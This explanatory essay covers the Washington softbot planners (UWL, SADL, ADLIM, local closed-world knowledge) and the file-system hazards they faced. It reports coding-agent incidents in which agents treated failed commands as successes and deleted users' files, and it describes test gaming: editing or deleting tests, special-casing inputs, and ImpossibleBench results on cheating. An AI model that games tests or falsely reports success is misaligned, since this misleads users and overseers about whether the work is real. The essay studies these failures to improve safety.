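Here is the group's operator for the word-counting command, with most of the brackets and the truth values left out. A name that starts with a question mark is a blank that the planner fills in while planning.

| Line of the operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `find-out (isa file.object ?file)` | The item is a file |
| `find-out (isa directory.object ?dir)` | There is a directory |
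| `find-out (name ?file ?name)` | The file has this name |
| `find-out (parent.directory ?file ?dir)` | The file is in that directory |
| `satisfy (protection ?file readable)` | The file is readable |
| `satisfy (current.directory softbot ?dir)` | The softbot is in that directory |
| `observe (character.count ?file !char)` | The command gives the number of characters |
| `observe (word.count ?file !word)` | The command gives the number of words |
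| `observe (line.count ?file !line)` | The command gives the number of lines |

The first six lines are preconditions. Four are labeled `find-out`, which means the planner should check whether they are true without changing anything to make them true. The other two, on the current directory and the file's protection, are labeled `satisfy`, which means the planner may make them true by any means it has. Changing the current directory is harmless because it only takes a `cd` command. Changing the file's protection is riskier. If the file is unreadable, the planner may add a `chmod` command, so a request to count words could change the file's security settings.

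The last three lines are effects that only provide information. The names with an exclamation mark are run-time variables, which have no values until the command has run. The planner can choose `wc` to get a word count without knowing what the count will be. A run-time variable can also stand for a truth value, as when a command checks whether a printer is idle.

In the softbot's records, `?file` is an object and its name is a fact about that object. The `wc` command receives only a name, and counts the contents of whichever file has that name in the current directory. The operator has to represent the file and its name separately, which is why it needs so many lines to describe such a simple command.

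### The operator for `ls`

Golden and colleagues give the operator for `ls` in the notation of their later planner, XII. The operator has four preconditions: the softbot is using the C shell, it is in the right directory, the directory is readable, and the softbot has the directory's full path. Its single effect is that, for every file in the directory, the softbot learns that the file is there and learns its name and full path. The file is a run-time variable because `ls` may list files that the softbot had no record of.

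Two further lines connect the operator to Unix. One sends the text `ls -a` to the shell. The other names a function, `ls-sense`, which converts the shell's reply into values for the run-time variables. A program that does this conversion is called a wrapper. If the directory `/tex` contains `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex`, the shell prints those names as plain text, and `ls-sense` turns each into a file object. The first object has the name `paper.tex`, the path `/tex/paper.tex` and the location `/tex`.

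The wrapper can also introduce errors into the softbot's records. `ls -a` prints `.` and `..`, which stand for the directory and its parent, along with the other names, and a careless wrapper would record them as ordinary files. Unix also allows a line break inside a file name, in which case a wrapper that reads one name per line would record two nonexistent files and miss the real one.

A coding agent usually has no such wrapper. The harness passes the text to the language model, which interprets it again each time. The model can handle output that nobody planned for, but it does not build a table of facts that another program could check.

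### Effects that nobody wrote down

Deleting one file leaves millions of others unchanged, too many to list in the operator for `rm`. Planners therefore assume that anything an operator doesn't mention stays the same. This is usually called the STRIPS assumption, after an early planner, and Golden (1999) uses that name in *Acting on information*.

The assumption saves a lot of writing, but if whoever writes an operator forgets to list something the command can destroy, the planner will treat that thing as safe.

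A designer might describe `mv a b` with two preconditions, that file `a` exists and that the softbot has permission to write to the directory, and one effect, that the file called `a` is now called `b`. Whether this description is correct depends on what `b` was before the command ran.

| `b` before the command | What `mv a b` normally does | What the planner expects |
|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | Renames `a` to `b` | The same |
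| A file | Renames `a` to `b` and destroys the old `b` | The old `b` survives |
| A directory | Moves `a` into it, as `b/a` | `a` is now called `b` |

In the second case, if the softbot had a record of the old `b`, its records would now show two files with the same name in one directory, which Unix does not allow. A hands-off constraint against deleting files would not prevent the loss, because the planner checks constraints against the effects listed in the operator, and this operator lists no deletion. A proof that the planner is sound does not help either, because it assumes the operators are correct.

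The designer could add the missing effect, which is that `mv` deletes any file already called `b`. The planner would then detect the danger. Alternatively, the designer could add a precondition that nothing called `b` exists, and the softbot would have to run `ls` first if it did not know whether this was true. Another program could still create `b` between the `ls` and the `mv`, so it would be safer to use Linux's `--no-clobber` option, which stops `mv` from overwriting an existing file.

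A more cautious default would be to mark everything as unknown after a command except what the operator specifies, but the softbot would then have to inspect the whole machine again after every step, which is impractical. The group instead marked only particular effects as unknown. In XII, for example, the operator for `compress` makes the file's length unknown because the planner cannot tell in advance how small the file will become. But Golden and colleagues still required whoever wrote an operator to specify every effect, so an effect the writer hadn't thought of could not be marked as uncertain.

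### Copies, pipes and archives

The group never managed to describe some very common commands adequately. In 1999 Golden, by then at NASA's Ames Research Center, looked back on years of writing descriptions for the Internet Softbot. Golden reports that the group never represented copying cleanly or accurately. It could not represent pipes at all, which Unix users constantly use to feed one command's output into another. The `tar` command, which packs many files into one archive, was "out of the question".

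Accurate descriptions of commands mattered for safety as well as usefulness. One of the group's ideas for clearing a disk was to back up files before deleting them. Without an accurate description of copying, a planner cannot soundly infer that a backup has the same contents as the original.

Copying is hard to describe because the STRIPS assumption preserves only facts about things that already exist. A copy is a new object, so the planner starts with no facts about it. Golden's example is `gzip`, which produces a compressed version of a file. If the original contains a picture of the Martian rock called Yogi, so does the compressed version. The two files share almost all their other properties too, and nobody could list them all.

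Pipes raise another difficulty. In the earlier operators, the effect of `ls` is what the softbot learns after the wrapper has interpreted the command's output. In a pipe, the next command receives the output text itself, which those operators don't describe.

Golden proposed a new language, ADLIM (Action Description Language for Information Manipulation). It handles copying with a "frame effect", written `frame(x, y)`, which means that everything true of *x* before the action becomes true of *y* afterwards, unless another effect of the same action contradicts it. The operator for `gzip` then needs one frame effect and two exceptions, for size and compression.

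ADLIM handles pipes by describing output as text. The effect of running `ls` on the directory `/bin` is that the output contains, for each file there, a line equal to the file's name. A planner can use this description to work out what the next command in the pipe will receive.

Golden combines the two in an operation that had been out of reach, copying a whole directory tree to another machine. One `tar` command packs the files and sends the archive through a pipe, and a second unpacks it on the other machine. Each record in the archive is identical to the original file except that it has a shorter path and no location on any machine. Unpacking creates files with new paths and a new location, and the frame effects carry over all their other properties from the records.

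Goals need the same care. Golden imagines a user who wants a block list of everyone who has sent a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line. If the goal requires only that those people be on the list, a softbot could satisfy it by listing everyone who had ever written to the user. ADLIM therefore has a stricter form of goal, which requires the list to contain those people and nobody else.

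The paper gives definitions and examples but reports no experiments, so it is hard to know how well a planner could have used the language. It also doesn't solve the overwriting problem. ADLIM treats an output as something that did not exist before the action, and Golden's operator for unpacking an archive lists no effect on a file already at the destination path. In practice `tar` normally replaces that file, so the omission could destroy a user's work, although Golden does say that his examples omit some minor details.

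### What happens to a command line before it runs

An accurate operator for `rm` is still not enough, because the shell rewrites a command line before running it. For instance, it replaces the wildcard `*` with a list of file names, and it normally leaves out names that begin with a dot. The command `chmod g+r *`, meant to make every file in a directory group-readable, would therefore miss a hidden file such as `.login`, even though `ls -a` lists it.

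Spaces in file names also cause trouble. The shell reads `rm old notes.txt` as a command to delete two files, `old` and `notes.txt`. Putting quotation marks around the name prevents this, but quotation marks can cause errors too. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user of the code editor Cursor blames nested quotation marks for its agent deleting far more than intended.

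Symbolic links cause problems even when the shell passes on the right name. A symbolic link points to another file or directory, and running `chmod` on the link normally changes the permissions of its target, which may be in another directory. An operator written as if each name belonged to a file in the current directory will not represent this change correctly.

The best-known accident with an empty variable involved Steam, the games service run by Valve. In January 2015 a Linux user reported that Steam's start-up script had deleted his files. The script contained the command `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, where `STEAMROOT` was supposed to hold the path of Steam's folder. He had moved that folder, and the script failed to find the new path, so the variable was empty. The shell then expanded the remaining `/*` to everything at the top of the file system.

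A variable can also be empty because the command is running in the wrong shell. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, another Cursor user describes an agent that built new file names from a variable that exists in bash but not in zsh, the shell it was using. Every file got the same name, so each overwrote the one before. The group's operator for `ls` began with a precondition about which shell was running, and a similar line on a renaming operator would have caught this.

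Static analysers can find some of these mistakes without running the script. They look for risky patterns or work out what values a variable might have. ShellCheck, a widely used free tool, warns about commands like the one in the Steam script. It suggests writing `${STEAMROOT:?}`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty.

This is useful for a coding agent, since a harness can run the check on each command the model writes. But an analyser that processes only the script cannot determine whether a file called `b` already exists on a particular machine. A planner could check this with `ls`, if its operator for `mv` required this information.

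### When a command fails

Etzioni and colleagues reasoned that if a command failed, either the operator or the softbot's model of the machine was wrong. They expected later versions to investigate which. Rodney only backtracked, as it did when it could not remove a threat, and left any mistaken operator in the library. Backtracking also did not undo changes on the disk, so if a command had moved half the files before it failed, those files stayed in their new location.

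When a command succeeded, Etzioni and colleagues had Rodney update its records with the effects listed in the operator. This is reasonable if the operator lists every effect. But `mv a b` succeeds even when it destroys an existing `b`, so with the faulty operator above, Rodney would have recorded the new name and had no sign that anything was missing.

Unix commands report success or failure through an exit status, a number that is normally zero for success. Other values need some interpretation. For example, the search command `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matching lines, which may be what the user wanted to know, and 2 when an error occurs.

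Coding agents can mistake failed commands for successes and successful ones for failures. In *Cursor fails to use mv*, a user complains that commands failed in the sandbox but appeared as successes. In *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*, from 2025, a user describes the reverse: the agent moved or renamed files correctly, but took this for a failure and tried again in other ways. These individual complaints concern particular versions and do not show how common either error is. A false success is usually more dangerous, because the agent goes on to run commands that depend on a step that never happened.

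### The Gemini CLI file loss

A false success appears to have started one of the most widely reported file losses of 2025. In July, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. According to Slashdot, he described himself as a curious product manager, not a developer.

Gupta published his own account under the title *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. A Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage quotes his instructions and the main commands. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in, and to move the files there into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Events then went roughly like this:

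1. The agent could not rename the folder it was in, so it tried a different approach.
2. It ran `mkdir` to create the new folder beside the current one. By Gupta's account this failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move the files.
4. Subfolders were still in the old location, so it tried to move those separately.
5. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and could not find it. He asked the agent to reverse the changes, but it could not find the files either.

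The model then wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It added that `mkdir` had probably failed silently, that it had misread the moves as successful, and that the files were now in an unknown location.

Gupta's explanation is the `mv a b` problem repeated for many files. If the destination folder does not exist, Windows can treat its name as a new name for the file. Each file would then have been renamed "anuraag_xyz project" and overwritten the one before it, leaving only the last. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarises the case this way but says the tool "allegedly" did so. A news account in the same database repeats the explanation without that qualification.

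There are good reasons to doubt this part of the story. Gupta said that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and had written the analysis with the help of AI. In the discussion on frontpage, one commenter said that `move` stops with an error if told to send several files to a single new name. Another pointed out that the overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and that none appeared in the output. The critics also disagreed with each other, as a third claimed that Windows would have created the missing folder. The model's admission of fault doesn't establish what happened, because it was a guess from the same output that the model had already misread. Gupta's report is good evidence that he lost his files and that the agent was wrong about where they were, but how they disappeared remains uncertain.

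Rodney's crude response to failure would have helped here. Its plan would have had a causal link from `mkdir` to `move`, so if `mkdir` failed, Rodney would have backtracked before moving anything. But Rodney would first have had to notice the failure, and checking the exit status works only if the program reads it correctly. Listing the directory right after `mkdir` would have been a more direct test.

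A backslash at the end of the destination could also have made the `move` command check that the folder existed. The backslash marks the destination as a folder, so when one commenter tried moving a file to a missing folder this way on Windows, the system reported that it could not find the path and moved nothing.

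## Questions answered by changing the world

When a Unix program crashes, the system can save the contents of its memory in a file called a core dump, which helps programmers find the fault. Core dumps can be very large, so users often want to delete them. Etzioni and colleagues use one to show how a planner can destroy the wrong file. A planner given the goal of finding a file named `core-dump` may rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump`. This meets the goal, but if the softbot then deletes `core-dump`, the paper is gone.

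### The plan that deletes the paper

Suppose a user wants to delete `core-dump`, and the only file the softbot has on record in the current directory is `paper.tex`. A classical planner, which assumes that its records are complete and correct, could build the plan like this:

1. It starts with `rm core-dump`, which has the precondition that some file is called `core-dump`.
2. No file on record has that name, so the planner looks for an operator that can make the precondition true. It finds `mv`, which changes a file's name.
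3. It adds `mv paper.tex core-dump`, with a causal link from this step to `rm`.
4. It checks for threats to the link and finds none.

Both steps of the plan will work. The causal link makes matters worse, because the planner would treat any step that restored the paper's old name before the deletion as a threat and move it elsewhere in the plan. If the directory contains a core dump that is missing from the softbot's records, `mv` will normally overwrite it, and the user will lose both files.

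Adding an operator for `ls` would not be enough to prevent this. Listing the directory might reveal a file called `core-dump`, whereas `mv` is certain to produce one. A planner that treats the two as equally good ways to reach the goal would not favor `ls`.

Etzioni and colleagues trace the mistake to how the planner handles descriptions. "The file named `core-dump`" is meant to identify a particular file, so the planner should not change a different file to fit the description. It should search the files without renaming any until it finds the right one.

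An action can make sense for one goal and be absurd for another. Golden gives the example of a softbot that plans to compress the file `aips.tex` by compressing everything in the directory `/papers`. This works only if `aips.tex` is in `/papers`, so the softbot can either check that it is there or move it there. But if the user has asked where `aips.tex` is, moving it to `/papers` and then listing that directory is useless. The softbot would report that the file is in `/papers`, which would be true only because the softbot had moved it there.

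### What satisfy, find-out and hands-off permit

UWL deals with this by labeling the conditions in a goal the same way as the preconditions of `wc`. The planner may achieve a `satisfy` condition by any means, but it must determine that a `find-out` condition is true without changing it. Rodney usually ensured this by allowing only `observe` effects to achieve a `find-out` condition.

When the goal uses `find-out` for the file's name, the planner can no longer use `mv` in the core-dump example, because `mv` changes the name, which is a `cause` effect. It has to use a command such as `ls` instead. If the listing includes a file called `core-dump`, the softbot can delete it. If the softbot finds no such file anywhere, the request correctly fails.

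A `hands-off` constraint against deleting files would also save the paper, but it would rule out the deletion that the user asked for.

The weakness of `find-out` is that "without changing it in the process" leaves open how long the ban on changes lasts. The ban is meant to keep the answer accurate, but it can stop the softbot from getting an answer if it lasts too long. Suppose a user wants to find the compressed file that contains the word "budget". The softbot has to identify the compressed files, then decompress them to search their text. If `find-out` requires those files to stay compressed for the whole plan, the softbot can't finish the search.

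Renaming causes a similar conflict. Golden's example is the goal of finding the file currently named `paper.tex` and renaming it to `kr.tex`. The softbot must not create a `paper.tex` by renaming some other file, but it must rename the right file once it finds it. Banning renaming throughout would make the goal impossible, while leaving it unrestricted would allow the core-dump mistake. According to Golden, most planners of the time could not express this goal.

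Rodney could avoid some of these conflicts because its request language worked in two stages. In one example from the report on Rodney, the softbot selects Lisp program files that contain the text `*dc*` and then replaces that text with `*plan*`. After each replacement, the file no longer matches the description, but this does no harm because the softbot has already chosen its files. The description had to be true only during selection, though this worked only for requests that a user could split into the two stages.

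### Asking what was true at the start

Golden and Weld made time part of the goal in *Representing Sensing Actions: The Middle Ground Revisited* (1996). Their language, SADL (Sensory Action Description Language), built on UWL and added the label `initially`. Golden defines `initially(P, tv)` to mean that by the end of the plan the softbot must know whether *P* was true when it received the goal. The truth value, *tv*, may be unknown at first.

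Changing *P* cannot answer this question, because it only hides *P*'s original value. Once the softbot has observed that value, it may change *P* freely, so the planner has to protect *P* only from the start of the plan until the observation.

Here is how the four labels apply to the condition that a file is named `core-dump`:

| Label | What the planner may do | Can it rename `paper.tex` to meet the condition? |
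|---|---|---|
| `satisfy` | Make the condition true, or observe that it is | Yes |
| `find-out` | Observe it without changing it | No |
| `hands-off` | Nothing that changes it | No |
| `initially` | Observe what held at the start, then change it if necessary | No |

The order to delete the core dump needs an `initially` condition on the file's name and a `satisfy` condition that the same file no longer exists. Renaming the paper does not help, because the paper was not called `core-dump` when the user gave the order. Renaming `paper.tex` to `kr.tex` also becomes possible as a goal, with `initially` on the old name and `satisfy` on the new one. In the search for "budget", the softbot can note which files are compressed, decompress them and read them. A further `satisfy` condition can require it to compress them again, and Golden notes that the two labels together can express this kind of tidiness.

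In SADL, a user can also ask whether a file is in a certain directory with a `satisfy` goal, but the answer has to be true at the end of the plan. The softbot could move the file there and truthfully answer yes. A user who wanted to know where the file was before the plan ran would need `initially`.

Golden also raised the problem with researchers outside the softbot group. Goldman and Baral (1998) report in *Robots, softbots, immobots* that he spoke at a 1997 workshop about the limits of planners' languages for goals that involve gathering information. They add that the problem was particularly urgent for softbots but affected any planner working with incomplete information.

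In his 1999 paper on ADLIM, Golden built the distinction into the form of every goal. He argues that it makes no sense to ask for the value of something that can change without specifying when to sample it. The left side of an ADLIM goal therefore refers to the situation before the plan, *s*₀, and the right side to the situation after its last action, *s*ₙ. In slightly simplified notation, the order to delete the core dump becomes:

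name(*f*, *s*₀) = `core-dump` → not exists(*f*, *s*ₙ)

The goal requires that any file *f* called `core-dump` at the start be gone at the end. Renaming the paper changes its name only after *s*₀, so it doesn't affect which files the goal covers.

### What the labels leave unprotected

The formula above would still be true if the softbot deleted every file on the disk. Golden's stricter form of goal would protect the paper from deletion, but the softbot could still move it, overwrite its contents or make it public.

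The other labels have the same gap. An `initially` condition on a file's name protects only that name, and only until the softbot has observed it. To list a private directory, the planner may still add a `chmod` command, as it might for a word count, and the goal doesn't require the softbot to restore the permissions.

Weld and Etzioni tried to deal with such side effects through standing rules, called dont-disturb constraints, instead of a separate `hands-off` constraint for each one.

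The labels also depend on accurate operators, and they cannot prevent another program from replacing `core-dump` between the listing and the deletion. If that happens, `rm` will delete the replacement.

### Coding agents and tests

Coding agents face a similar problem when a user asks them to make a program's tests pass. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the programmer expects. It works as a sensor, much as `ls` does for the softbot. The user wants a working program but has asked only for passing test results.

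Suppose a function that calculates medians returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and a test expects the correct answer, 2.5. An agent could make the test pass in any of these ways:

- correct the function;
- change the expected answer in the test to 3;
- delete the test or mark it to be skipped;
- add a line to the function that returns 2.5 for this exact list.

Only the first repairs the program. Changing or removing the test resembles renaming `paper.tex`, because the agent gets the result it was looking for by altering what it was supposed to check. Adding a special case for one list leaves the test unchanged, but the function is still wrong for other lists.

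*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models take such shortcuts. It alters the tests in programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the written instructions. In one version, a test expects a wrong answer, and in another, two tests expect different answers for the same input. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 passed roughly three-quarters of the SWE-bench tasks in which a test expected a wrong answer.

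A high score does not mean that GPT-5 would cheat on three-quarters of ordinary tasks. Most real tests can be passed honestly, and an agent that can do so has less reason to cheat. An agent may also pass because it detected the contradiction and treated the test as the better guide to what the user wanted. But some real tests contain mistakes, and a user who sees only that every test passed will not learn that the agent ignored the instructions.

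Golden's division between the start and the end of a plan suggests a partial remedy. The harness can save the tests before the agent begins, then run the saved copies on the finished program. In the median example, this would catch an agent that had changed or deleted the test, but not one that had written a special case for the one list, since the original test would still pass. To catch the special case, the harness needs extra tests that the agent has never seen.

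Banning agents from editing tests would be too strict. If a user asks for a function to report an error when it receives an empty list, and an old test expects it to return zero, the agent should update that test. Similarly, when told to rename `paper.tex`, the softbot had to change the name it was using to identify the file. The harness could keep the old test and show the user both versions, so they can decide whether the change was justified.

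### Where the comparison fails

The softbot's mistake is to treat a question as an order to change something. A request to make tests pass, however, is an order to change something. If it were labeled `find-out`, the agent would run the tests, report the failures and leave the program broken. The request needs `satisfy` for the program's behaviour and `hands-off` for the tests, at least until the user agrees to change them.

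The causes also differ. A classical planner renames the paper because its goal language cannot distinguish finding a file called `core-dump` from creating one. Once the goal has the right label, a correctly built planner will not return the renaming plan, however long it searches.

A coding agent works in English, which can easily express the difference between repairing a program and editing its tests, so its failures are more likely to come from its training and instructions. Developers often train coding models with rewards for passing tests, and if a model can pass those tests without solving the problem, this may reward it for cheating. A prompt that stresses passing every test can also encourage cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models cheated, and stricter instructions reduced cheating. But an instruction not to edit the tests only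 makes tampering less likely, whereas a `hands-off` constraint on the softbot rules out every plan in which an operator's listed effects would violate the constraint.

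## Acting on an incomplete picture of the file system

A ban on harmful effects works only if the softbot can determine which files a command will affect. To remove a directory safely, it needs a complete record of the contents, but it may have a record of only some of them.

No agent can hold a full model of a file system. A machine may have millions of files, each with a name, a size, an owner, permissions and contents. Some are in directories the agent is not allowed to read, and other people and programs change files while the agent works.

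Reasoning about missing information also takes a lot of computation. If a softbot is unsure whether each of 20 files has a backup, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million. Shaked and Weld (2003), in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information*, rule out listing every possible state of something as complex as a Unix file system. They add that commands such as `ls` can return an unlimited amount of information, so a planner cannot determine in advance how many files it will have to handle.

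### Three records for five files

Suppose the directory `/tex` holds five files: `intro.tex`, `paper.tex`, `proofs.tex`, `notes.tex` and `thesis.tex`. The softbot's records list only the first three and show that each has a backup on tape. `notes.tex` also has a backup, but `thesis.tex` does not. The user tells the softbot to remove the directory if every file in it has a backup.

A classical planner makes the closed-world assumption, which means that it treats anything missing from its records as false. To check a statement about every file, it checks each file on record. All three files on record have backups, so the planner concludes that it can remove the directory. It runs `rm -r /tex`, which deletes the directory and everything in it, including the thesis, which was missing from the records. The softbot's records were correct but incomplete, and it treated them as complete.

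The closed-world assumption is reasonable for some records. If a train is missing from a complete timetable, passengers can conclude that it doesn't run. The assumption can even make a softbot more careful, since one that assumes an unrecorded backup doesn't exist will at worst make an unnecessary copy. But a softbot that assumes an unrecorded file doesn't exist may delete the only copy of it.

Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown. This prevents the mistake, but Shaked and Weld warn that on its own it leads to "paralysis". Even after the softbot has listed `/tex` and recorded all five files, it has no grounds for concluding that there is no sixth. It needs some way to record that the list is complete. The following table shows how its conclusions would change if it had one:

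| Assumption and information | Is `thesis.tex` in `/tex`? | Does every file in `/tex` have a backup? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed world, three files on record | No | Yes |
| Open world, three files on record | Unknown | Unknown |
| Open world, complete list of five files | Yes | Unknown |
| Open world, complete list and a check of the tape | Yes | No |

The choice of command matters too. The softbot could delete the three recorded files by name and then run `rmdir /tex`, which removes a directory only if it is empty. That command would fail because two files remain, so the thesis would survive even though the softbot has no record of it. Running `rm -r` instead would delete everything in the directory.

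### Local closed-world knowledge

The Washington group's solution was local closed-world knowledge (LCW), a record that the softbot has complete information about a limited area. The softbot made such a record after looking up everyone called Mitchell at CMU. Its information about people elsewhere could still be incomplete.

In XII, Golden and colleagues use two databases. The first holds individual facts, such as the fact that `paper.tex` is in `/tex`. The second holds statements of the form LCW(Φ), where Φ is a pattern with one or more blanks. The definition is:

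LCW(Φ) holds if, for every way θ of filling in the blanks, whenever Φθ is true in the world, the first database contains Φθ.

An LCW statement means that the softbot has a record of every true instance of a pattern. For example, LCW(parent.dir(*f*, `/tex`)) means that the softbot has a record of every file in `/tex`. A pattern can also combine conditions. LCW(parent.dir(*f*, `/tex`) ∧ length(*f*, *l*)) means that the softbot has a record of every file in `/tex` and its length.

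When the planner needs to know whether a file called `foo` is in `/tex`, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks for the fact in the first database. If the fact is there, it uses the recorded value, true or false.
2. If the fact is missing, it checks whether the second database implies complete information about the files in `/tex`. If so, the answer is false.
3. Otherwise, the answer is unknown.

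A single LCW statement therefore replaces an endless list of names that are not in the directory.

The command `ls -a` creates this kind of record because it lists every entry in a directory. XII derives the matching LCW statements from the operator, so whoever writes the operator doesn't have to add them by hand. The command `wc paper.tex` also creates a small record, because a file has only one word count. Once the softbot has recorded the count as 42, it can conclude that every other number is wrong.

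The softbot can also combine records. If it has complete lists of the files in `/tex` and of the files that Smith owns, it can find all of Smith's files in `/tex` without running another command.

Before a softbot deletes files, it matters what its LCW record covers. Plain `ls` leaves out hidden files, so an LCW record based on it could be false. The command `ls -a /tex` lists the names of subdirectories but not the files inside them, which `rm -r /tex` would also delete. The softbot would need complete information about every level of the directory tree before concluding that `rm -r` was safe.

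### Goals about all files

XII has two main ways to achieve a goal about all the files of some kind. One is to use a command that covers the whole group, such as `chmod g+r *`, without learning which files are there.

XII can also obtain local closed-world (LCW) information first. If the user wants to print every file in `/papers`, XII plans and runs `ls -a`, then adds a print step for each file it finds. It therefore runs part of the plan before the rest exists.

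The first method saves work, but it is a poor choice for deletion. `rm *` can delete a group of files without the softbot finding out what they were. Golden and colleagues note that deleting all the files in `/tex` gives the softbot complete information about the directory's contents, whatever it knew before. This is logically correct, since the softbot can then conclude that no files are left. But deleting files to find out what is in a directory would be even worse than renaming a paper to find a core dump.

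Requiring LCW before a deletion lets the softbot examine each file first. In the example, it would find all five files, check the tape for the two new ones, and discover that the thesis has no backup. It does this only because the user made backups a condition of removing the directory. If the user had ordered the removal without that condition, the planner could run `rm -r /tex` without listing any files.

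### Information loss and domain growth

The softbot's own actions can make a complete record incomplete. XII therefore protects an LCW record with its own causal link, which can be threatened in two ways.

Information loss occurs when an action makes a recorded fact unknown. Suppose XII runs `ls -la` to find the length of every file in `/papers`, then compresses `myfile.txt`. That file's length is now unknown, so XII no longer has complete information about the lengths, though it still has a complete list of the files.

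Domain growth occurs when an action adds a new member to the group. If XII moves `xii.tex` into `/papers`, it may not have a record of that file's length. Moving a file out doesn't cause this problem, because the softbot still has the lengths of all the remaining files.

The planner can often deal with either threat by changing the order, for instance by compressing the file before it lists the directory. Golden and colleagues also describe two other repairs:

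- **Shrinking** makes sure that the affected file falls outside the group. If the softbot needs information only about PostScript files, moving in a file of another type does no harm.
- **Enlarging** obtains the missing information about a new file. After moving `xii.tex` into `/papers`, the softbot can look up its length.

Suppose a plan checks that every file in `/tex` has a backup, moves `draft.tex` into the directory, and then removes the directory. The move is a domain-growth threat because it adds a file that the check didn't cover, so the check no longer justifies removing the directory. XII could put the move before the check or confirm that `draft.tex` has a backup too.

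LCW has trouble with exceptions, however. *PSIPLAN* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2000) gives the example of a softbot that knows which files in `/tex` are PostScript files, except for one file, `fig`, whose format it doesn't know. An LCW statement cannot express "all except `fig`", so the softbot must discard the whole statement. It keeps its record that `a.ps` is a PostScript file, but can no longer conclude that a file is not PostScript just because it has no record of it being one.

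Babaian and Schmolze's alternative, called a ψ-form, combines a general negative statement with a list of exceptions. In this case, the statement is that `/tex` contains no PostScript files except `a.ps` and possibly `fig`, so the softbot has to check only `fig`. They show that reasoning with ψ-forms takes polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The difference affects efficiency more than safety. A softbot that discards an LCW statement treats more facts as unknown, so it may repeat a search but will not mistake a partial list for a complete one. A softbot that uses ψ-forms could record that every file in `/tex` has a backup except possibly `thesis.tex`, and then check only that file.

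### The XII experiment

LCW also helps a softbot decide when to stop searching. Golden and colleagues imagine one looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. If the airline provides a complete list and no fare is low enough, the softbot has no reason to ask every travel agent about the same flights. Without a record that the list is complete, it would keep trying other sources, and might contact the same travel agency several times because the agency appears in more than one directory.

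XII uses local closed world (LCW) information to avoid unnecessary observations at three points. It leaves out observation steps when it already has complete information about a goal. It checks again when it chooses a specific value, such as the directory a step refers to, because it may have complete information about that directory. It also checks just before running a step, in case an earlier command has supplied the answer.

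To measure how much work this saved, Golden and colleagues connected XII to the Unix softbot and gave it two sets of problems. The problems were simple file searches and moves, such as finding a file that contained the word "theorem" and had more than 5,000 words. The softbot ran real commands, including `ls`, `wc`, `grep` and `mv`. Both databases were empty at the start of each experiment, but the softbot kept its records between problems.

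| Problem set | Version | Plans examined | Steps executed | Total CPU seconds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | With LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | Without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | With LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | Without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

Without LCW, the softbot failed to complete eight problems in the first set and one in the second within the limit of 100 CPU seconds per problem. With LCW, it completed every problem, either by achieving the goal or, for the nine unsolvable problems, by establishing that it could not. In a typical file search, it ran 16 redundant `ls` commands and 6 redundant `pwd` commands without LCW, and none with it.

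LCW helped more in the first set, where the softbot without it examined almost nine times as many plans and executed 13 times as many steps. These totals would probably have been higher without the time limit. When a goal was impossible, the softbot without LCW kept searching for something that would satisfy the goal, whereas the softbot with LCW could fail quickly.

The timeouts make the speed comparison harder to interpret. If each one used the full 100 seconds, they account for about 800 of the 966 seconds in the first set and 100 of the 160 in the second. That leaves about 60 seconds for the 13 problems in the second set that the softbot completed without LCW. With LCW, it took 94 seconds for all 14. A fair comparison would require the times for individual problems, but the totals do not show that LCW made easy problems faster. Maintaining the records added less than 15 percent to the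 time spent on each plan, so it may have slowed some of them.

In the experiment, Golden and colleagues measured efficiency by counting plans, steps and seconds, but they did not count lost files or unwanted changes. Running fewer commands may prevent some side effects, such as changing a directory's permissions in order to list it again. But the experiment did not test this, or whether LCW would stop the softbot from deleting the wrong directory.

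### When the records are wrong

XII's reasoning depends on every recorded fact being correct and on nobody else making hidden changes that invalidate the records. The second assumption fits Unix poorly because other people are active on the system, which was one reason the group had chosen it.

Suppose the softbot lists `/tex` at 10:00 and finds that every file has a backup. At 10:02, the user saves a new file there called `results.tex`. The softbot has no record of this file, and its LCW record still marks the list as complete, so it concludes that the file does not exist and removes the directory at 10:05. A false LCW record is more dangerous than none, because without one the softbot would have treated the file's presence as unknown.

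Even a complete and current list of file names would not be enough. If the user edits `paper.tex` after the last backup, the tape has only the old version. The file "has a backup" in one sense, but deleting the file would destroy the new work.

The 16 extra `ls` commands in the XII results were therefore redundant only if no one else had changed the directories since the softbot last checked. On a shared machine, one of those repeated listings might have revealed `results.tex`. LCW saves time by giving the softbot a reason not to look again, but the softbot should look again before a deletion if its information may be old.

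The softbot made some allowance for changes in the world. In a footnote, Golden and colleagues say that it attached expiry times to the beliefs in both databases and could recover from errors caused by incorrect information. Once a belief expired, the softbot had to check again.

The expiry time of a listing should depend on how often the directory changes and what the softbot plans to do with the information. Suppose other users and programs change `/tex` at random, once an hour on average. The chance that a listing is out of date after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which is about 2 percent after one minute, 15 percent after ten minutes and 63 percent after an hour. A ten-minute-old listing may be good enough for a search, since the softbot can look elsewhere if a file has moved. It is much less suitable for a deletion, because the softbot cannot restore a deleted file that has no other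 copy.

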